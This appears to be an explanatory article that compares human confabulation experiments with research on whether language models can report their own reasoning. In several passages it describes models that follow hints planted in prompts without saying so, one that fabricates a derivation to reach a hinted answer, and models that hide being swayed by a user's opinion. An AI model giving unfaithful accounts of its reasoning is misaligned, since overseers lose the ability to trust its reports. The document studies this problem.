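# Human confabulation research as a benchmark for language model self-knowledge

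## What confabulation is and how a self-report can be checked

Confabulation is a false or ungrounded account of oneself, given without intent to deceive. Neurologists first used the word for patients with damaged memories. Psychologists later found something similar in healthy people who explain their own choices, and researchers now ask for the same kind of explanation from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Both people and models usually give plausible reasons, but plausibility is poor evidence that a reason influenced the choice.

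In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. One solution is to tie a weight to a cord and swing it. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, people struggled until Maier set a cord moving, as if by accident, and they then found the solution within 45 seconds. When he asked how they had thought of it, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." Only a third realised he had given them a hint, according to PsyBlog's *Why Problem Solving Itself is a Puzzle, Even to Poincare and Picasso*.

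Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced part of what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds 36 and 59. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the total and one that works out the last digit, which together produce 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Their tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, but they reasonably guess that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately, without such a guide. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) compare this case to the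 fictitious explanations people give of their own thinking, though they add that the evidence for the parallel is still thin.

### What counts as confabulation

*Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the term "confabulation" to Sergei Korsakoff's descriptions of amnesic patients. In *Stranger than Fiction*, the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti (2017) gives the example of Henry, whose memory is impaired by frontal brain damage. Henry correctly reports that he is married and has four children, but he says he has been married for four months, when it has been 30 years. He explains the children by saying, falsely, that they were adopted. Henry fills a gap in his memory with something plausible and isn't lying, but he then needs a second story to reconcile the first with having four children.

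In 1987 Michael Kopelman divided confabulations into two kinds. Provoked confabulations are fairly brief wrong answers to direct questions, while spontaneous ones are confident, elaborate stories. Schnider, von Däniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, tested this distinction on 16 amnesic patients. They classed patients as spontaneous confabulators if they had ever acted on a confabulation, and measured provoked confabulation by counting the wrong words patients produced in a verbal learning test. Each form could occur without the other, which suggests that they are separate disorders rather than mild and severe versions of one. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* objects that a number of confabulations fit neither category. The experiments on healthy people and on models resemble the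 provoked form because the answers are given in response to questions.

Extending the word to people without brain damage requires deciding what is wrong with a confabulation. Some definitions require the story to be false. Bortolotti prefers those that require it to be ill-grounded, meaning that the speaker lacks evidence for it, because a person without evidence can still be right by accident. For memory, Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that the fault is causal. A confabulated memory does not depend in the right way on what the person earlier took in, so it can still be true.

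Bortolotti shows what is at stake with three imaginary shoppers, adapted from an experiment in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the paper behind much of the modern debate. Each shopper picks the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and says it was the brightest.

- Sylvia really did think it the brightest and chose it for that reason. She is wrong about the stockings and right about herself, so she does not confabulate.
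- Roberto chose it because of its position and has no idea that he did. He confabulates.
- Swati also chose by position, but she hears "why?" as a request for a justification. She offers a good reason for choosing stockings and never tries to report a cause.

All three say the same sentence, so the sentence alone can't distinguish their cases. Swati's case also complicates the addition example. Someone who asks a chatbot how it got 95 may well want to know how to add 36 and 59, and the schoolbook method is a good answer to that question. It is a false report only if the question was about what the network did.

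Writers on AI often use "confabulation" more loosely, for any fluent falsehood. Anthropic applies "confabulate" to a model that makes up an answer about a person it knows nothing about. *The Character of Confabulation* applies Kopelman's categories to a small model's replies to trivia questions and classes 66% of them as confabulations when the model reasons in writing first. These are errors about the world, but from here on the word covers only false accounts of oneself. If a model gives the wrong date for a battle and says it looked the date up when it didn't, only the claim about looking it up is a confabulation.

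### Three questions about one answer

Suppose the researchers had asked the model, after it did the sum, what it had answered, whether the answer was right, and how it had reached it. The model could have read the answer off the page and been rightly confident in it, but it would still have described its method incorrectly. People are also better at some of these questions than others, and much confusion comes from treating success on one as success on the rest.

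*Knowing the causes of a choice* is what Maier's subjects lacked, and Roberto too.

Bortolotti stresses that people who confabulate about a choice still know which choice they made. This is usually true, but in experiments on choice blindness, people can accept and defend an option they rejected a moment earlier.

Knowing whether one is right is part of metacognition, the monitoring and regulating of one's own thinking. Metacognition also includes the feeling of knowing, the sense that one would recognise an answer one can't recall. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of being good at metacognition. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A student who says she is 70% sure of every answer and gets 70% of them right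 is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity, because her confidence is the same whether she is right or wrong.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model's input is text called its context, which includes any instructions, the user's question and the model's earlier replies. The model processes this text through a series of layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers called activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is.

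Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. They then fine-tune it, training it further on chosen examples or rewards, so that it behaves as an assistant. The original text contains many examples of people explaining themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic points out that a model can learn from such examples to sound introspective whether or not it is.

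Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The written steps become part of the context, so they can affect the answer, but they don't necessarily describe how the model reached it. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the square root of 0.64, they could see the intermediate step it stated, the square root of 64, inside the network. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes reported a calculation that they found no trace of.

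When a user asks a language model "why did you say that?", the question is added to the end of the context, and the network runs again over the longer text to generate new tokens. This procedure doesn't require the new computation to use whatever produced the earlier answer. The model can use just the text of that answer to generate the reason a person would probably give.

A model can sometimes draw on its earlier computation, though, because activations from earlier parts of the context can influence later ones. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply, and the model afterwards said the word was an accident. When he also added a pattern standing for "bread" to the activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on those earlier activations and not just on the visible text. Lindsey calls such abilities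 highly unreliable and says that failure is still the norm. There may also be a limit on how much a model could ever report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the internal patterns Claude can readily put into words account for less than a tenth of its internal activity.

### Introspection and privileged access

Introspection is learning about one's own states by a route that an outsider does not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while others have to infer it from your face, your words or a physiological measurement. This advantage is called privileged access, and a system has it when it can use information about itself that an equally informed outsider cannot.

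According to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025), a model's self-report only has to accurately describe an internal state that helped cause the report to count as introspective. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this definition is too broad. For example, suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he reads it and correctly reports a fever, his report meets the definition, because it is accurate and the fever helped cause it. But a bystander could have learned of the fever in the same way.

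Song and colleagues therefore require a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. A definition for machines needs some such limit on computation because engineers with access to a network can copy it and read every activation, so nothing in it is private in the way that hunger is. The model might still be able to get the same information with less computation than an outsider would need.

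Lindsey sets four conditions for a model's report of its own internal state. The report must be accurate. It must also be grounded, so that a different internal state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already produced. Finally, the model must in some way register the state as its own before putting it into words. When a model describes itself as "a transformer-based language model", the report is accurate but not grounded, because the model learned the phrase in training and would repeat it whatever its internal state. Grounding is close to a condition Bernecker sets for genuine memory.

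The fourth condition is the hardest to test, and Lindsey says he has only indirect evidence for it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) focus on this condition in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, where they treat privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection. A trivial rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number crosses a threshold could detect tampering very well, but nobody would say that it monitors itself. They conclude that current evidence does not establish introspection in this strong sense. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is more optimistic. It defines introspection as a model's reasoning about its own policy, roughly its dispositions to respond, and reports that leading models do have privileged access to their own policies. The two papers disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "introspection" means.

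### A known truth and an outsider

Under any definition, testing a self-report requires a known truth to compare it with. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The reply listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which is false because the model had no means of doing so. According to the reply, the model had also started by thinking about the key characteristics of elephants. Something in the activations may loosely correspond to that, but this claim can't be scored because nobody knows what the right answer would be.

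In a good experiment, the experimenter knows the correct answer before asking for a self-report. The experimenter can introduce an influence, as Maier did with the cord, record what the subject chose, ask questions with known answers, or set an internal quantity such as a model's temperature. Comșa and Shanahan found that Gemini could sometimes use text it had just written to judge correctly whether its temperature was high or low, and they accepted this as a minimal case of introspection.

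A model can also report correctly on itself by using general knowledge, so a test should compare its reports with an outsider's. Song and colleagues repeated the temperature task on four other models and varied the kind of sentence the model had to write. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, largely regardless of the real setting. The researchers then showed the same instructions and sentences to models that had not written them. The writers judged their own temperature no better than these outsiders did, and neither group did better than chance, so whatever the models knew about temperature was general knowledge about language models.

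One way to check whether a person's predictions of her own choices show self-knowledge is to compare them with a stranger's. Suppose a woman predicts which of two options she will pick in 100 situations and gets 70 right. A stranger who sees the same descriptions of the situations also predicts her choices. If he gets 70 right too, a fair idea of what people tend to pick is enough to explain her score. If he gets 55, the 15-point gap is the evidence of self-knowledge, and a report of her score alone would omit it.

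The comparison is misleading if the outsider sees less than the subject or is worse at the task, because either will make the subject look insightful. The outsider does not have to be a person or another language model. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models had predicted labels derived from their own activations, and used a simple classifier that saw only the input as the outsider. The classifier matched the models, so the models' original scores had not required access to their activations.

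A tie gives no evidence that the subject has privileged access, but it doesn't rule it out, since she may look inward and arrive at the same answers a stranger would guess. A win may not show privileged access either, because the woman may simply remember what she picked last week, and a model may beat an outsider because training has stored facts about its habits. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to give randomly chosen weights to different features of a problem, and the models then reported those weights accurately. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett's team acknowledged that the reports might reflect stored self-knowledge. To tell stored facts from a reading of the present state, an experimenter has to change the state and see whether the report changes with it.

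## Experiments that plant a cause and ask for the reason

Because Maier set the cord swinging himself, he knew something about his subjects' thinking without having to ask them. Later experimenters turned this into a standard design. They give two groups the same task but change one thing for one group, such as the order of the options or a list of words to memorise beforehand. If the groups answer differently, the change caused the difference. The experimenters then ask people in the affected group to explain their answers and see whether anyone mentions the change.

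Someone who mentions the real cause may still not have observed it at work. Maier knew of another cue, a weight twirling on a cord, that helped nobody solve the puzzle. He showed it to some of his subjects before he set the cord swinging, and all of them said that the useless cue had helped and the swinging cord had not. Nisbett and Wilson point out that this casts doubt even on the reports of the one-third of Maier's subjects who named the right cue.

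### Stockings, detergent and electric shocks

Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment began by chance when they tried, without success, to vary the smell of clothes laid out for shoppers and found that position had an effect instead. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried look, as if they had misheard the question or thought the interviewer was mad.

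Some of them may have suspected the truth and denied it to avoid looking silly, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. Their word-association experiment gave people less to be embarrassed about. 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". The experimenters expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to think of Tide. All eight cues raised the share of people who gave the expected answer, on average from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but when asked why they had said Tide, they almost never mentioned the pairs. They said things like "My mother uses Tide" or "I like the Tide box."

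When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the words had probably affected them. To check whether this was partial self-knowledge, Nisbett and Wilson compared these reports with the size of the effect. Suppose 20 of 100 people who learned a cue say Tide, and so do 10 of 100 who didn't learn it. The cue then accounts for about 10 answers, though nobody can tell which 10. For each of the eight words, they divided the number of people who reported an influence by the estimated number of answers due to the cue. If people were accurate, the result would be close to 100%. It ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words nobody reported a real influence, and for others far more people reported one than the cue could have affected.

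In 1966 Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people a placebo and told some of them that it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, which people also feel when they receive electric shocks. They expected people who could blame the pill for these symptoms to tolerate stronger shocks, and those people did take four times the amperage that the others did. An interviewer then told them they had taken more than average and asked why. A typical answer was that the person had built radios at 13 or 14 and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the interviewer explained the hypothesis, people typically found it interesting and thought it was probably true of many others, but not of themselves.

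These interviews were unpublished and covered a dozen people, so they carry less weight than the other two experiments. Nisbett and Wilson argue that it matters little whether the pill worked, as the study's theory holds, by leading people to blame it for their symptoms. Either way, the comparison between groups shows that something about the pill and its description changed what people did, and people left it out of their accounts.

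People also made the opposite mistake of citing influences that had no detectable effect. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched a documentary while someone ran a power saw in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said that it had lowered at least one rating. Other students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. The passage had the same emotional impact whether or not it included a description of the baby's messy crib, but 86% of those who read the description said it had added to the impact.

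Nisbett and Wilson explain both kinds of error in the same way. They propose that someone explaining a choice judges what would plausibly lead a person to choose that way, rather than remembering how she made it. People cite a noisy saw because it seems likely to spoil a film, and they overlook a stocking's position on a table because it seems irrelevant to how well the stocking is made. The same method gives the right answer when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice. For example, if a stranger hits a man, the man will correctly say why he dislikes the stranger.

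They admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, which would normally be a serious bias. But most of the influences they expected to affect people had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did. Their predictions were no more accurate than their subjects' reports.

### What observers guessed

If self-reports come from general theories about people, someone who wasn't in the experiment should be able to produce the same ones. Nisbett and Wilson described the word-pair experiment to outsiders and asked how likely each cue was to affect each answer. The outsiders' guesses tended to agree with the influences the students had reported, but both the guesses and the reports had slightly negative correlations with the cues' actual effects.

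Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran a fuller version of this test. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how each factor had affected each rating. Observers who had seen no file answered questions such as how much they would like someone they knew to be physically attractive.

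The table gives the correlations that Nisbett and Wilson report, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Rating | Readers' reports with observers' guesses | Readers' reports with the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

For three of the four ratings, the readers and the observers agreed closely and were both wrong. This is good evidence that the two groups shared the same mistaken theories. It is weaker evidence about what happens when people explain themselves accurately, because the readers didn't do so here. The intelligence rating helps with that question. The readers were nearly perfect, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated .98 with the true effects. Everybody knows that good credentials make a person seem clever, so the readers could be right without observing their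 own thinking.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report should not count as awareness of a cause unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess. They accepted that people sometimes pass this test. A woman who knows that she loathes being slapped on the back by strangers can explain her reaction to such a slap better than an observer could. In their view, she is drawing on private knowledge of her past reactions and still has not directly observed the slap causing her dislike.

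### Objections from psychologists and philosophers

In 1978 Smith and Miller replied that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that left subjects unable to identify them. An experimenter learns that position matters by comparing many people's choices, but a shopper sees one table once. To know that position influenced her, she would have to know which pair she would have picked if they had been in a different order. Some shoppers would have picked the same pair anyway, and they were right to say that position made no difference. On this view, the shoppers lacked evidence, and their failure reveals little about introspection.

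This is a strong objection to the claim that people are blind to their own minds, but it does less to defend the subjects' reports. A shopper who can't know what influenced her could say that she doesn't know. The subjects in these experiments usually named a reason instead, and Bortolotti calls such an account ill-grounded.

Smith and Miller also objected to the statistics. They reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes. The published correlations are fragile. Each rests on only five points, the group averages for five factors, and averaging removes whatever a reader knew about how her own reaction differed from other people's. Smith and Miller also called the thesis unfalsifiable, and it comes close when Nisbett and Wilson attribute wrong reports to misapplied theories and right ones to theories that happened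 to fit. But the observer comparison makes the thesis testable, because it would count against Nisbett and Wilson if subjects were reliably more accurate than the observers without relying on private facts about their past.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that demand characteristics, the cues from which people work out what the experimenter wants to hear, undermine the experiments. If an experimenter apologises for the noise and then asks whether it affected your ratings, "yes" is the cooperative answer. The paper also calls the similarity between subjects and observers a confounded test. An observer who hears a description of the experiment could pick up the same cues as the subject, and the two would then agree whatever the subject could introspect. Nisbett and Wilson concede the point about demand characteristics for the experiments in which people reported influences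 that weren't there. The objection is weaker for the stocking and word-pair experiments, where people failed to report an influence even when the question practically suggested it.

Researchers have long faced the problem of how hard to question people about what influenced them. In one set of studies, an experimenter said "good" or "uh huh" whenever a subject produced, say, a plural noun, and the subject began to produce more of them. Early investigators reported that people had no idea this was happening. Later ones questioned people at length and found that everyone who had learned was aware of the link. Newell and Shanks raised the weakness of awareness tests again in their 2014 review of research on unconscious influences. A few casual questions can miss what people know, but long questioning can give them the idea. Nisbett and Wilson add that praise is such a plausible cause that anyone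 would guess it.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, asked what verbal reports can be expected to contain. In their model, people who think aloud report the information they are attending to in short-term memory. A student who thinks aloud while naming a detergent might accurately report an image of her mother's kitchen, but the model gives no reason to expect her to report a memorised word pair that affected her without entering her attention. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's results fairly well but makes them much less alarming, because people can still report much of what passes through their minds, even if the cause of a choice often isn't part of it.

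*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, goes further. It argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. On this view, a shopper in the stocking experiment might compare the four pairs, find the last one sheerest and choose it for that reason. Like Bortolotti's Sylvia, she would be describing her decision correctly, and position would explain why the last pair looked sheerest. Nisbett and Wilson did not record how each pair looked to each shopper, so we can't tell from their data which shoppers were like Sylvia and which were like Roberto. The word-pair experiment has a similar problem. A cue that raises the frequency of an answer from 10% to 20% leaves plenty of room for other causes, and as Nisbett and Wilson admit, "my mother uses Tide" may have been true and more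 important.

Researchers also disagree about how confabulation feels. The philosopher Peter Carruthers held that people can't tell from the inside whether they are confabulating or introspecting. Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, reply that people who confabulate typically have low confidence in what they say. The man who built radios fits their description, since his answer began "Gee, I don't really know." If they are right, confabulated reasons are a problem partly because listeners ignore the hesitation. Nisbett and Wilson instead expected people to feel most certain when a cause was plausible and easy to bring to mind, whether or not it had any effect. They described how to test this but reported no test.

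### Hints in a prompt

This design suits language models better than people. Researchers can put the same question to the same model dozens of times, with and without the planted cause, so they don't have to infer what one person would have done from what another did. The problem Smith and Miller raised remains, because the model still gets only one version of the question when it explains its answer. But the researchers know much more precisely whether the cause mattered in that case.

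The planted cause is usually a hint at an answer, and the report is often the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it names the factors that produced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested the effect of position, which had also influenced the stocking shoppers. They rearranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same place, such as B. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then picked the option in that place, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% when the bias pointed to wrong answers. The models wrote detailed arguments for those wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

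Those models are now outdated, and they had no special training in reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They put a statement such as "the answer is C" in the prompt. The models usually gave that answer, often when they would have answered differently without the hint. Claude acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The earlier models never did, but a reader of the newer models' reasoning would still have missed the hint in most cases.

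An omission may not always make an explanation unfaithful. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that tests of this kind can overstate the problem, and they don't expect a model to write down everything it computes. They ask that the conclusion depend on the stated steps and that no critical cause be missing. (They also want the reasoning to be sound, but an account of bad reasoning can still be faithful.) Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32". If the model works through Pythagoras' theorem and then answers 32 without mentioning that line, its explanation omits what a reader would need to understand the mistake.

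In one such case, researchers at Anthropic gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4", and it wrote out a derivation that arrived at 4. They traced the model's internal computation and found that it had worked backwards from the hint. The last step would give 4 only if the cosine was 0.8, so the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Without the trace, the experiment would show only that the answer depended on the hint, not whether the model copied the answer and wrote steps to fit it or rechecked its work because of the hint.

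Tracing a model's computation can also reveal a gap between its explanation and its method when nobody has planted a cause. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but a partial trace shows a different method, part of which Barez and colleagues liken to a lookup table. They class such cases as incomplete explanations rather than false ones, which seems generous here because the model described a method it didn't appear to use. The example also tests something harder than a hint test does, because a hint is in the prompt for the model to read, whereas nothing in the addition prompt told the model how it adds.

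Many researchers still rely on models' written reasoning. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and used GPT-4o to sort them by how much they relied on it. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or a safety argument depended on the reasoning being a true account of how the model worked. The same was true of 14 of 35 papers on medical AI.

More recently, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested two open models from Alibaba's Qwen series, the small Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B, with written reasoning switched off. After a model answered, they asked it why. Some multiple-choice questions included hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". When the hint had changed the answer, the small model named it 9% of the time and the large one 38%. In another test, the models judged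 who was in the wrong in a personal dispute after the user had given an opinion. When that opinion had swayed the verdict, the small model admitted it 1% of the time and the large one never did. These figures are not directly comparable with Chen's, which concern reasoning written before the answer rather than explanations given after it. But they make it hard to believe that size alone solves the problem.

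### Causes that nobody planted

Hint tests are narrow because the researcher always knows what to look for. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to find out by experiment why models do odd things in ordinary use. It runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. It then proposes causes, edits the prompt to remove or change each one, runs the model again and counts how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the explanation.

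In one case Google's Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 responses Gemma misstated the range, in this example as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error fell to 1 in 30. With the names "upper" and "lower", it occurred 57% of the time. Removing all the surrounding code made no real difference, and adding a comment that explained the parameters helped only a little. The words "max" and "min" evidently influenced Gemma's answer more than the arithmetic did, even though Gemma had traced the arithmetic correctly step by step in the same response.

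Another case closely resembles the stocking experiment. Qwen3-8B, this time with its written reasoning switched on, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model chose it every time and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been "a big hit". When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted a reason like fame, because it would plausibly explain a person's choice.

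Karvonen and colleagues use the measured results of the edits as the truth, rather than the investigator's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit would substantially change a certain behaviour. They count the claim as true if the edit moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved it by 15 or less. The false claims are plausible, since the investigator had thought each one worth testing.

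They first used these claims to test tools that read a model's activations. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted which claims were true, either from the transcript alone or with help from one of three tools. One tool answers questions about activations, another describes them in sentences, and the third breaks them down into labelled features. The score was the chance that Opus would rate a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. With Gemma as the target, Opus scored 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. The tools' output usually mentioned both the thing that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. The sentence-writing tool stated the causal connection for only 0.6% of the true claims. At least with current tools, access to a network's internal state evidently does not guarantee access to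 the causes of its behaviour.

### A model against its double

The same claims can test self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model its own transcript and asked whether a particular edit would have changed what it did. Without training, the Qwen models did very poorly. When asked whether removing a hint would change the answer, the small model almost always answered yes and the large one almost always answered no, regardless of whether it would.

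The researchers then trained both models on tens of thousands of claims with known answers. The models improved considerably, even on kinds of prompt not included in the training. In the test with the user's opinion, the trained small model said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 9% of those where it hadn't. The large model still said yes too rarely, in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, but it never said yes where the opinion hadn't mattered.

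Claude Opus 4.8 served as an outside observer, reading only the transcript, with no access to the models' activations. On claims held out from the training data, the trained models came within 0.03 of its score and did not clearly beat it, so their accuracy is not clear evidence of introspection. Nisbett and Wilson's observers had also mostly tied with their subjects, but both groups scored close to zero. Here both were reasonably accurate, which means that a careful reader can see much of what causes a model's behaviour.

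Opus is much more capable than either Qwen model, though, so its skill might have compensated for its lack of inside information. Karvonen and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison, using a method that Binder and colleagues introduced in 2024. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict its own behaviour and trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, to predict Qwen's behaviour from the same 23,944 examples. Then they reversed the roles. If a model has privileged access to its own workings, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same examples. But the other model did equally well in both directions, across two sets of 1,497 and 1,392 claims.

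Other teams' results conflict on whether this holds generally. Binder's team had also found no advantage in tests with hints, but Li and colleagues (2026) found one with the same pair of models that Karvonen's team used. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why. Such advantages may be fragile, or a model may have to learn its general habits from the data before inside information helps. A model could reach that stage quickly with hints, which are simple, but might need far more examples for the varied behaviour in CHIVE. The null result therefore applies to two small models and this amount of training.

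### When a missing cause is within reach

Nisbett and Wilson established that people asked about a decision a few seconds or minutes after making it often leave out a cause that mattered. They did not claim that people can never observe how they reach a decision. To show that, they wrote, one would have to interrupt people in the middle of deciding, warn them to pay attention and coach them in introspection, and nobody had done this with the shoppers.

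Training gives a rough idea of what coaching might do for a model. Besides the yes-or-no predictions, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour in full, using the investigators' reports as examples, none of which came from the hint tests. When asked why it had reached its verdict on a dispute, the large Qwen model cited the user's opinion in 61% of the cases where that opinion had affected the verdict, which it had never done before training. Its earlier failure to mention the opinion therefore didn't mean that it had no access to the cause.

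The model also credited the user's opinion in 31% of the cases where it had made no difference. Without that figure, a rise in admissions could mean only that the model had learned to credit the opinion whether or not it mattered. The small model learned little more than this. It credited the opinion in 84% of the cases where it mattered and 82% of those where it didn't, much like the students who reported more influence than the word pairs could have had. Opus, asked to explain the same verdicts from outside, credited the user's opinion every time. The training also didn't make explanations more useful in general. On the varied behaviour that CHIVE had found, the trained models' explanations helped weak readers predict what an edit would do, but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

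On the disputes, the large Qwen model was better than Opus at identifying when it had given way to the user. That gap could come from privileged access or from training, since the Qwen model was trained on thousands of reports on its own behaviour and Opus was not. A double trained on the same reports might have done just as well, but Karvonen and colleagues ran that comparison only for the two small models and their yes-or-no predictions.

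## Experiments that swap the answer

The shoppers who chose the rightmost stockings couldn't tell that position had influenced them, but each knew which pair she had picked. Choice blindness experiments test whether people reliably know even what they chose. The experimenter secretly replaces a person's choice with the option she rejected, then asks why she chose it. If she explains the swapped option, she is giving reasons for a choice she never made. Nisbett and Wilson had to infer errors from group averages, but here the experimenter knows that a particular person is wrong.

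### Two faces and a hidden card

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick. The experimenter holds up two photographs of women's faces, each with a second card hidden behind it that shows the other face. The participant points to the face she finds more attractive. The experimenter lowers the pictures and slides her the hidden card, which shows the face she did not choose, while his sleeve covers the picture she chose. She picks up the card, and he immediately asks why she chose that face.

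In the experiment, 120 people chose a face from each of 15 pairs, and the experimenter swapped three of each person's choices. The researchers excluded two people from the analysis because they saw how the trick worked. The others objected at the time to 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. People with unlimited time did somewhat better, but they objected to no more than 27% of swaps between dissimilar faces. Across the whole experiment, people missed swaps between dissimilar faces about as often as swaps between similar ones.

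Afterwards an interviewer asked increasingly direct questions about whether anything had seemed odd. If people reported nothing, the interviewer described the trick to them as a hypothetical experiment, and 84% of those who had missed every swap said they would have spotted it. The interviewer then revealed the trick, and anyone who claimed to have noticed could sort through the pictures and pick out the swapped ones. Counting every kind of detection, people caught 26% of the swaps.

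People explained swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as real ones. Some of their reasons could only refer to the card in their hand, as when someone who had chosen a blonde claimed to prefer dark hair. Others could only refer to the original choice, as when one person praised a woman's smile while holding a picture of a solemn face. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people may also be confabulating when they explain their real choices, since their explanations of real and swapped choices are so alike. The similarity alone doesn't show this, because a person can sound equally sure whether or not she is drawing on a memory of her choice.

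The researchers didn't tell participants to watch for swaps, and had no doubt that most people would have caught them at once if asked to. The experiment therefore measures how well unsuspecting people check the outcome of a choice, not how well they could check it if they were trying.

### How far the rate varies

Other researchers have swapped the outcomes of many other kinds of choices. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), people tasted two jams or smelled two teas, then sampled their favourite again after the experimenters had secretly switched the contents of the containers. They detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

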